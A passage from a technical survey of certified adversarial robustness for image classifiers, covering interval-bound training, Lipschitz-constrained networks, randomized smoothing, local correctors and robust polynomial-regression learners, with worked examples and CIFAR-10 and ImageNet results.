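Training with IBP has usually led to higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate. One reason for IBP's advantage is that training can change the network until the intervals become tight. In the example, a single neuron max(0, 2x₂) could replace h₁ − h₂ without changing m wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0. IBP would then find the exact range of m, from 0.2 to 1.0. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*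 (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that training with IBP tightens a network's intervals in this way, while training with other bounds does not.

Some work attributes the poor results of training with tight bounds to a loss that is harder to minimize and can jump as the weights change. For example, when a ReLU's input t could be negative or positive, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either 0 or t, whichever leaves the smaller gap. A tiny change in the weights can switch the bound from one line to the other and make the loss jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

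The drawback is that the network has to avoid neurons whose effects cancel, which restricts the functions it can represent. In an earlier benchmark at radius 2/255, pure IBP training reached 67.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2% for De Palma's adversarially trained network. The intervals are also very wide in an untrained deep network, so De Palma's training starts with the ordinary loss and then raises the radius from 0 to its final value over 80 passes through the data.

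### Mixing attacks with bounds

Recent methods combine the attack-based loss with the bound-based one. A weight α between 0 and 1 moves the result from pure adversarial training to pure IBP:

- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.
- CC-IBP averages the leads m found by the attack and by IBP, then computes the loss from the average.
- SABR finds an adversarial example and runs IBP only on a small box around it.

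In the example with r = 0.2, the logistic loss is 0.60 if an attack finds the true minimum lead, and the IBP loss is 0.80. If SABR uses a box of half-width 0.05 around the point (0.6, 0.25), the lowest lead is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. This loss is closer to the true worst case than the IBP loss, but the box leaves most of the ball unchecked.

De Palma used α = 0.01 for CC-IBP at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 1% has a large effect, because interval bounds in a deep network are so wide that their loss can be far higher than the attack loss. At the larger radius, a network probably needs a much stronger push towards tight intervals before a verifier can prove its robustness.

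### Verification after training

A mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. After training, a separate program has to look for a certificate for each test image, usually by branch-and-bound. It first tries linear bounds. If they fail, it picks a neuron whose input can be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately.

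At r = 0.25 in the example, linear bounds give a lowest lead of −0.05, which proves nothing. Splitting on the second neuron settles the matter:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and m = h₁ − 0.2, which is at least 0.3.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.1.

Both cases are safe, so the label is certified. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so verifiers have a time limit and count an image as uncertified when they reach it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. At 2/255, De Palma's best method had a certified accuracy of 64.4% and an accuracy of 70.6% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is between the two.

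The benefit of branch-and-bound depends on the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list earlier results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, linear bounds alone certified 51.4% of test images, and full verification with branch-and-bound raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255, it raised the share only from 34.6% to 35.4%. Verification can also take longer than training. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

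### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of this accuracy to the latter. Both train a teacher with PGD, then use it to guide a student with the same architecture.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's activations in the last hidden layer under attack, or the ends of their intervals, are far from the teacher's activations on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy hardly changed. Teachers trained without attacks gave worse results.

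AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares predicted probabilities. In the attack-based part of the loss, it replaces the true label with the teacher's probabilities for the clean image. These softer labels set a finite target for the gap between the student's class scores. If the teacher gives "horse" 80% and "deer" 10%, the student's score for "horse" should ideally exceed its score for "deer" by log 8, or about 2.1. The IBP part still uses the true label.

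### Do the reported gains survive fair tuning?

Each method has many settings, and most papers report a single choice that compares well with earlier work. Kaulen and colleagues instead gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same tuning budget of 300 trials per benchmark. CROWN-IBP is an older method that uses linear bounds for the final output and intervals for the layers before it. For each method, the researchers looked for all the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, where no other setting improved one without lowering the other. The table gives one of these trade-offs for each retuned method, alongside the published results for the two teacher-based methods.

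| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean, r = 2/255 | Certified, r = 2/255 | Clean, r = 8/255 | Certified, r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
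| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds improves on IBP by about 8 points in certified accuracy and at least 10 in clean accuracy. But part of the earlier gap came from poor tuning. CROWN-IBP had reached only 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy in an earlier benchmark, so retuning added almost 9 points of clean accuracy and almost 4 of certified accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy has stalled. All the methods are within 1.5 points of each other, and the original IBP does better than most of the later ones.

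Retuned SABR also matches CC-Dist at 2/255 without any teacher. They differ by less than half a point, which is about the largest standard deviation Kaulen and colleagues found between repeated runs. But Kaulen and colleagues did not test the teacher-based methods, and better tuning might improve those too. When Melis and colleagues compared the two teacher-based methods using the same code, teacher and main settings, CC-Dist certified only 59.8% of images at 2/255. They acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap.

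All the figures in the table are probably too high, because the researchers chose settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a separate validation set instead, every method's trade-offs at 2/255 became worse. Some of this decline may come from training on less data, since the validation set used a fifth of the training images.

At 8/255, making robustness provable still lowers accuracy substantially. De Palma's teacher had a clean accuracy of 78.2% and an accuracy of 41.6% under AutoAttack. The student reached 55.1% and 36.8%, and the verifier certified 35.5% of the test images, which is almost all of those the student classified correctly under attack.

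### Certificates from the Lipschitz constant

Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. Let F(x) be the list of scores for all classes. F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance s never moves F(x) by more than L·s. With Euclidean distances, a certificate follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the adversary moves the input by δ, which changes the scores by a vector v. By definition, ‖v‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.
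2. The gap g between the top score and a rival score changes by the difference of two entries of v. This difference is at most √2·‖v‖, with equality when the two entries are opposite and the rest are zero.
3. The rival cannot catch up as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ < g.

The label is therefore safe up to a radius of

g / (√2·L),

where g is the gap between the top two scores. With L = 1, a gap of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.424, just over 108/255. For the maximum norm, if no score can change by more than L times the size of the perturbation, the denominator becomes 2L. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network, with no search and no splitting into cases.

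Any network built from standard linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If each of 20 layers can stretch vectors by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 3,300 and the certificates are useless. A large gap does not by itself make a prediction robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary network whose gap on a CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

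Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1. They usually choose orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A matrix that shrinks vectors also satisfies the limit, but it wastes part of the gap. If each of 32 layers shrank differences by 10%, only 3% would remain at the end. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain suitable matrices:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² during training pulls the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
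- A formula turns unrestricted parameters θ into a valid matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal.
- The optimizer itself moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that each update turns one orthogonal matrix into another.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third approach in *LipNeXt*. They also had to replace convolutions, the usual image-processing layers, which combine neighbouring pixels with learned weights. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It also takes the absolute value of some features instead of using the ReLU, which discards negative values.

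Training must also widen the gap between the true class's score and the next highest, because a network with L = 1 can have valid certificates with radii close to zero. A typical loss penalizes any image on which this gap is less than √2·r.

### What the constraint costs in fit

In principle, a classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant and still fit its training data well. If training points from two different classes are always at least 2ρ apart, one suitable function is half the difference between the distances to the nearest training point of each class. It has Lipschitz constant 1, classifies every training point correctly and certifies each one up to radius ρ. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain constrained ReLU networks can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded, closed region. Finding a network of practical size that also works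 on new images is much harder, and Hu and colleagues note that earlier constrained networks often fitted even small data sets poorly.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from their paper for Euclidean radii. AOL is an earlier design that rescales each weight matrix so that it cannot stretch any vector.

| Network | Clean | Certified, r = 36/255 | Certified, r = 72/255 | Certified, r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
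| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate on clean images but less robust at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images removed much of this problem. LipNeXt still lags far behind uncertified networks, the best of which on the RobustBench leaderboard has 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a larger Euclidean radius of 0.5 (about 128/255). On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certified 22.4% of images at radius 1.

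For maximum-norm attacks at 8/255, a constrained network, SortNet, also has the best certified accuracy among the methods that Melis and colleagues compare. SortNet uses a special architecture in place of standard ReLU layers. It reached a certified accuracy of 40.4%, almost five points more than AD-CERT, with a clean accuracy of 54.8%. At 2/255 its certified accuracy was 56.9%, eight points less than AD-CERT's.

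### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one norm and one radius. It shows that no perturbation within that radius changes the predicted label, but that label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by checking predictions against the true labels, which a user with a new image doesn't have. Certifying each new image takes one pass through a Lipschitz network but can take minutes with branch-and-bound, which De Palma considers too slow for real-time use.

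A certificate for one norm also guarantees some robustness in others, but at the radii compared here, a Euclidean certificate implies much more about maximum-norm robustness than the reverse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a maximum-norm perturbation of size s has a Euclidean length of at most √3072·s, or about 55s. A Euclidean certificate at 108/255 therefore covers every maximum-norm perturbation up to about 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt in the table thus has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at that radius, not far below AD-CERT's 65.1% at 2/255. Conversely, a maximum-norm certificate at 2/255 guarantees only a Euclidean radius of 2/255, because a Euclidean adversary can put the whole change into a single colour value.

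The proof also depends on the program that computes it being correct. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a published certifier that declared a network robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks succeeded within the certified radius. A common method for estimating how far a matrix can stretch vectors approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Rounding errors can have the same effect, and LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) enforce their Lipschitz limit only at randomly sampled points near the training data, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

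A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside the ball, even those that would not mislead a person. For example, brightening a whole image by 3/255 is barely visible, but a maximum-norm certificate with radius 2/255 does not cover it.

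## Repairing a trained classifier by sampling around each input

Randomized smoothing only requires running the classifier, whereas the certificates of the previous section depend on the inner structure of a network and usually on special training. To label an input, randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label.

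The vote removes small regions with the wrong label. In the earlier example, a classifier outputs 0 on 100 discs of radius 0.001 within a square of class-1 points. Suppose it outputs 1 everywhere outside the square. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate, only 0.125% of the noisy copies of a disc's centre land inside that disc. Label 1 wins the vote everywhere, including on the discs.

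Experiments with probabilistically robust learning showed that a network that withstands random noise can still fail under a deliberate attack. If the classifier instead takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, the adversary must change the outcome of the vote rather than a single prediction. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the new distribution mostly overlaps with the old one.

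### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated exactly how far the adversary has to go. Let the noise have standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and suppose the original classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then outputs A everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

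R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The proof looks for the worst original classifier that could have produced the share p:

1. The adversary moves x by δ, so the noisy copies now follow a Gaussian centred at x + δ.
2. The ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on the position along the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction.
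3. The worst classifier gives label A to the points where this ratio is lowest. These points form a halfspace whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. For this classifier, the move reduces A's share of the votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The votes alone cannot justify a larger radius, since the original classifier might be exactly this halfspace. The theorem assumes nothing else about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size and design. As x moves, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Voting therefore limits the rate of change, as in a Lipschitz network, but without constraining the network's layers. In the example with the discs, p is at least 0.99875 everywhere, which gives a certified radius of 0.06, so the adversarial risk at r = 0.04 falls from 53% to zero.

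With more than two classes, the runner-up class may have a share p_B well below 1 − p, and the radius grows to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If p is 0.6 and no other class has more than 0.1, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues still use the simpler formula in their experiments because it requires only an estimate of p.

### How many samples a certificate takes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each image:

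1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, output A and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

For example, let σ = 0.25 and suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A. The lower bound on p is 0.989, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. If all 100,000 copies get label A, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95, or 3.8σ, which is the largest possible with this many samples. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, all labeled A, and 5σ about 24 million. In practice, a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The table shows this trade-off on ImageNet, with each Euclidean radius in the row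 for the σ that certified the most images at that radius.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time. Predicting a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An adversary can exploit this by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier still has the right label there, but a program that estimates it from samples will often abstain.

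These radii protect much less against maximum-norm attacks. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers all maximum-norm perturbations only up to about 0.33/255. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the certified Euclidean radius can be about four times as large as for an image of 56 by 56 pixels. But the larger image also has 16 times as many colour values, so the guaranteed maximum-norm radius stays the same.

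### Training and denoising

The theorem still holds if the original classifier handles noise badly, but the votes are then close and the radii small. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image has a Euclidean length of about 194. Clean training images contain nothing like this noise, so Cohen and colleagues add noise with the same σ to the images during training.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reviews later training methods that take the vote into account. SmoothAdv searches for adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier and trains the original network on them. MACER maximizes the certified radius directly. Another method, Consistency, encourages predictions that are stable around each image and far from an even split between the classes.

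Another solution is to remove the noise before classification and leave the classifier unchanged. In 2020 Salman and colleagues put a denoising network in front of a pretrained classifier, and in 2022 Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict the noise in a corrupted image. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the original classifier, so the certificate remains valid. This approach can use strong existing networks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, for example, starts from an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy.

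Denoising is imperfect, however. If ε is the noise before scaling by σ and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the difference between original and denoised images on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grows with σ. The classifier therefore has to label images unlike those it was trained on. Their remedy resembles adversarial training, but they search over the noise for an ε that misleads the classifier after denoising, then train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy under Euclidean attacks than any earlier method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

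*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that additional denoising steps lowered clean accuracy because each step adds its own randomness. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The extra votes add to the lead of whichever class is already ahead, which increases the margin on easy images but can reinforce errors on hard ones.

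Smoothing compares well with Lipschitz networks on large images. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier from 2019 certified 37% of images (tested on a sample of 500), while the LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certified 22.4% in 2026. But smoothing can issue false certificates. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate below 0.1%, which they consider too high for applications that need absolute guarantees. They also put the computation for smoothing at thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, whereas LipNeXt needs one.

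Two methods from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates the predicted radii once on held-out data. This conformal calibration normally guarantees a low error rate on average over inputs like those in the held-out data. The guarantee does not hold for each input, and an adversary may choose unusual ones.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near x with a linear approximation and calculates how the noise affects it, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% previously reached by sampling with the same kind of noise. Such a large gain calls for caution because a linear approximation has none of the islands or folds that an adversary exploits.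 The radius is certified for the network itself only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error.

### Noise sensitivity and isolated points

Lange and Vasilyan use sampling for a different purpose. Instead of certifying one input at a time, they want to lower a classifier's boundary volume over the whole distribution while changing as few labels as possible. For a two-class classifier g, they measure how unstable the label is at x by the local noise sensitivity

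φ(x) = the probability that g(x + 10r·z) differs from g(x),

where z is a standard Gaussian vector, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10r in each coordinate. The average of φ(x) over the data is the noise sensitivity of g. A point is isolated if its local noise sensitivity is above 0.8, meaning that its label disagrees with more than 80% of its noisy copies. The isolation probability is the share of the data at isolated points.

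The repair is a local corrector, a procedure that computes the repaired classifier's output h(x) by querying g near x. It estimates φ(x) from g's labels on noisy copies of x. If the estimate is above 0.8, it outputs the opposite of g(x), and otherwise it outputs g(x). The corrector flips labels less readily than a majority vote, which would flip the label whenever φ(x) exceeded one half.

In the square with the 100 discs, the corrector again removes every disc. Almost all noisy copies of a point in a disc land outside the discs, so the point is isolated and its label flips. A point outside the discs has the same label as almost all of its copies, so it keeps that label. But a halfspace has no isolated points. At least half of the noise moves a point parallel to the flat boundary or away from it, so φ(x) is never above one half and the corrector changes nothing.

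The corrector can remove much larger regions than an opening can. With 100 coordinates and r = 0.01, a noisy copy is typically about 1 away from the original. If a ball's radius is below 0.93, fewer than 20% of the noisy copies of its centre stay inside it, so the corrector flips every point in the ball. An opening would keep any ball with a radius of at least 0.01.

### Why a stable point becomes robust

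Flipping isolated points makes other points robust. Suppose the estimated noise sensitivity at x is at most 0.1 and every estimate is accurate to within 0.01. Let x′ be any point within distance r of x. Lange and Vasilyan prove that h gives x and x′ the same label:

1. At most 11% of the noisy copies of x have a label other than g(x).
2. The noise is ten times as large as the greatest possible move, so the clouds around x and x′ are almost the same. The probability of any event differs between them by at most r/(2 · 10r) = 0.05. At most 16% of the noisy copies of x′ therefore have a label other than g(x).
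3. If g(x′) = g(x), then φ(x′) is at most 0.16. The estimate is at most 0.17, and x′ keeps its label.
4. If g(x′) ≠ g(x), then x′ disagrees with at least 84% of its copies. The estimate is at least 0.83, so the corrector flips the label of x′ to g(x).

An adversary may still find a point near x that g mislabels, but that point must be isolated, and h labels it correctly.

This leads to two guarantees. First, h and g differ only at isolated points, so the share of changed labels is at most the isolation probability. Second, h can be fragile only at points with noise sensitivity above 0.1. By Markov's inequality, the share of such points, and therefore the boundary volume of h, is at most ten times the average noise sensitivity. The isolation probability and the average noise sensitivity are the estimated quantities.

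The bound is loose. For a halfspace through the centre of a standard Gaussian distribution, with r = 0.01, the noise sensitivity is 3.2%, so the guarantee limits the boundary volume to 32%, but the actual boundary volume is 0.8%. The result is useful mainly for showing that boundary volume grows at most in proportion to noise sensitivity.

The proof also needs accurate estimates at every point the adversary could choose. For one fixed point, about 38,000 noisy copies give an estimate within 0.01 with 99.9% probability. But a ball contains infinitely many points, and one bad estimate is enough for an attack. Lange and Vasilyan therefore draw a single set of noise vectors and use it for all inputs, which also makes h deterministic.

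If g outputs the sign of a degree-k polynomial in d coordinates, then with probability 1 − δ, a set of order dᵏ log(1/δ)/ε² vectors is accurate to within ε for all points at once. With 100 coordinates and degree 4, dᵏ is 100 million. If each query is allowed to fail independently with a small probability, the factor dᵏ disappears and g can be any classifier.

### Classifiers that the corrector damages or cannot repair

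Low noise sensitivity is not enough, because the corrector may flip correct labels. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give the example of a band between two parallel flat boundaries r/100 apart. The noise is a thousand times the band's width, so only about 0.04% of the noisy copies of a point in the band stay inside it. Every point in the band is therefore isolated, and the corrector flips all their labels, leaving a constant classifier.

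For a band this thin, an opening would do the same, with little loss of accuracy. If r = 0.01 and the band runs through the centre of a standard Gaussian distribution, it contains only 0.004% of the data. The loss matters when the accuracy slack ε is even smaller. Lange and colleagues observe that retraining cannot help in this case either, because any classifier that matches the band to within ε also has an isolation probability above ε.

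The correction can do more harm when the band is wider. With accurate estimates, the corrector erases any band narrower than about 5r, although an opening would keep those wider than 2r. If a classifier is correct everywhere and has a band of width 4r, again through the centre, with r = 0.01, its ordinary risk is 0 and its adversarial risk is 1.6%. After the correction, both risks are 1.6%, so the classifier is less accurate but no more robust. Less noise would preserve more of these bands, but a move of length r would then change the votes more, so the proof would cover fewer points.

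Other classifiers are fragile even though they have no isolated points. For example, the sign of a product of 100 coordinates had a boundary volume of about 55% at r = 0.01. A noisy copy gets a different label when an odd number of coordinates change sign. The probability of this is close to one half here but never higher, so the corrector changes no labels and the boundary volume stays the same. A majority vote also helps little, because nearly tied votes give certified radii close to zero.

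Lange and Vasilyan therefore train a classifier that the corrector can repair, rather than applying the corrector to an arbitrary trained classifier. They first fit a polynomial under constraints that keep its noise sensitivity and isolation probability low, then turn it into a two-class classifier. This works for data that halfspaces describe well, because halfspaces have no isolated points, but even an intersection of two halfspaces can contain a narrow band of isolated points.

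### Testable sanitization

A user who receives a finished classifier cannot choose how it was trained and may know little about the data. Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, propose a form of repair for this situation. The algorithm may query the classifier f at any point and draw samples from the data distribution. It then has two options:

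- It accepts and returns a classifier that differs from f on at most a share ε of the data and has a small boundary volume.
- It rejects f as too risky to use.

The algorithm must be able to reject f because some classifiers, such as one that labels every point at random, have no robust classifier close to them. To rule out an algorithm that always rejects, it must accept whenever f belongs to a stated class, such as the classifiers with a small boundary volume. Zampetakis and colleagues show that measuring the boundary of f is hard, but the algorithm does not have to measure it, because it may accept a classifier with a bad boundary as long as the one it returns is good. Such repair matters when the trainer is not trusted, because it can remove weaknesses hidden near the data without anyone having to find them.

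The guarantee holds for every data distribution, whereas Lange and Vasilyan's requires distributions that resemble a Gaussian in certain ways. But if f has a small boundary volume at radius r, the repaired classifier has a small boundary volume only at a radius of about r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, that radius is about 55 times smaller.

Voting loses this factor because the noise has to be small. The promise about f covers only points within r of the data, and f may output anything beyond that distance. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, so the noisy copies stay within the promised region only if σ is at most about r/√d. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues then gives a radius of a few σ. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = r/100, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.038r. The certified radius grows only with the square root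 of the logarithm of the number of samples, so certifying the full radius r would take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ samples.

This calculation covers only methods that count votes. According to Lange and colleagues, Zampetakis and colleagues prove that the loss is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, for every algorithm in their distribution-free setting. Lange and Vasilyan's corrector avoids this loss because their setting is narrower. Its noise moves a point much further than r, but for a halfspace only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is of order r in any number of dimensions.

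The repaired classifier's accuracy also has a limit. According to the abstract in the programme of the theory conference STOC (2026), if the boundary is guaranteed only to be small, the achievable ε depends on its size, and this dependence is essentially optimal. A possible reason is that a classifier with a small boundary volume can contain thin bands whose points all lie close to the other label. These bands can have a total mass of nearly the boundary volume, and smoothing may erase them all. If the boundary is smooth as well as small, the algorithm can make ε as small as the user wants. The results also apply to halfspaces and to classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial. In November 2026 the full paper was still in preparation.

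## Learning algorithms with proofs of both accuracy and robustness

Lange and Vasilyan obtain a classifier that the local corrector can repair by modifying L1 polynomial regression, a standard way to learn halfspaces when none fits the labels perfectly. The method needs an assumption about how the inputs are distributed, such as a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* that without such an assumption, even a weak form of this learning task is computationally hard.

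### Polynomial regression

Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio developed the method, which has two steps:

1. Among all polynomials p of degree at most k, find the one with the lowest average of |p(x) − y| on the training data, where y is the label, 0 or 1.
2. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and give label 1 to every x with p(x) ≥ t.

The first step is a convex problem in the roughly dᵏ coefficients of p. The second step works for the same reason as thresholding in the exact convex relaxation described earlier. Once p(x) is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the share of thresholds that mislabel x is |p(x) − y|. The average error over all thresholds is therefore the average of |p(x) − y|, and some threshold does at least as well as this average.

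If some polynomial is within ε of the best halfspace on average, the fitted polynomial has loss at most opt + ε. A halfspace jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary, and a polynomial needs degree Õ(1/ε²) to approximate the jump this closely, where Õ means up to logarithmic factors. The running time is therefore d^Õ(1/ε²).

Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio extended the analysis to other classes of classifiers using the classifiers' Gaussian surface area Γ, which is the limit of the boundary volume divided by 2r as r shrinks to zero. In 2026 Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer improved the running time to d^Õ(Γ²/ε²). The method is therefore fastest for classes whose members have small boundaries, but it may return a classifier with a large boundary.

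This can happen because the method returns a thresholded polynomial, which need not belong to the class. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the true label is the sign of a product of 100 coordinates. Every halfspace misclassifies almost half the data, so opt is close to 0.5. The product is a polynomial of degree 100, which equals 1/ε², and its sign has an ordinary risk of zero. A learner that returns this sign as its classifier far exceeds the accuracy guarantee, but the classifier is the fragile example from earlier, with a boundary volume of about 55% at r = 0.01.

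The guarantee allows the classifier to be fragile even when a halfspace fits the data well. The polynomial may cross the threshold anywhere, as long as this mislabels no more than about ε of the data, so small regions may get the wrong label.

### Constraints that make the polynomial repairable

Lange and Vasilyan add two constraints to the first step. Their inputs may follow any distribution that is isotropic (mean zero and variance 1 in every direction), log-concave (the logarithm of the density is concave, so the data form a single cluster) and subgaussian (the tails are about as thin as a Gaussian's). The standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube both qualify.

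The corrector needs a classifier with low noise sensitivity and few isolated points, but neither requirement is convex for a thresholded polynomial. The program therefore applies substitutes to the polynomial itself. Let φ(x) be the average of |p(x) − p(x + 10r·z)| over Gaussian noise z. The constraints are:

- The average of φ(x) over the data is at most 100r + ε.
- The average of 10·max(0, φ(x) − 0.6) is at most ε. This quantity is at least 1 wherever φ(x) ≥ 0.7, so at most a share ε of the data can have such a high φ.

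Both are convex because φ is an average of absolute values of expressions that are linear in the coefficients of p.

The program has an accurate solution despite these constraints. The best halfspace satisfies them easily, since its average noise sensitivity is at most 60r and its local noise sensitivity never exceeds one half. Lange and Vasilyan take a polynomial that is close to this halfspace both on the data and on noisy copies of the data. Replacing the halfspace with this polynomial changes the two averages by only O(ε), so the polynomial also satisfies the constraints.

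The constants are large, however, so the theorem is informative only at radii much smaller than 0.01. At r = 0.01, the limit of 100r is already 1, which every two-class classifier satisfies.

### From several thresholds to one classifier

The algorithm must still choose a threshold to turn the polynomial into a two-class classifier. Averaged over all thresholds, the error, noise sensitivity and share of isolated points are all low, but a single threshold may not match all three averages. For example, if half the thresholds give 10% error and 4% noise sensitivity, and the other half give 14% error and zero noise sensitivity, the averages are 12% and 2%. Every threshold is then worse than average on one of the two measures.

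A classifier could draw a threshold at random for every query, but then two neighbouring points could get different labels merely because the draws differed. Lange and Vasilyan instead divide the space into a few slabs and use one threshold in each:

1. Draw about 100/ε² thresholds and estimate the three quantities for each. Every threshold becomes a point in three-dimensional space.
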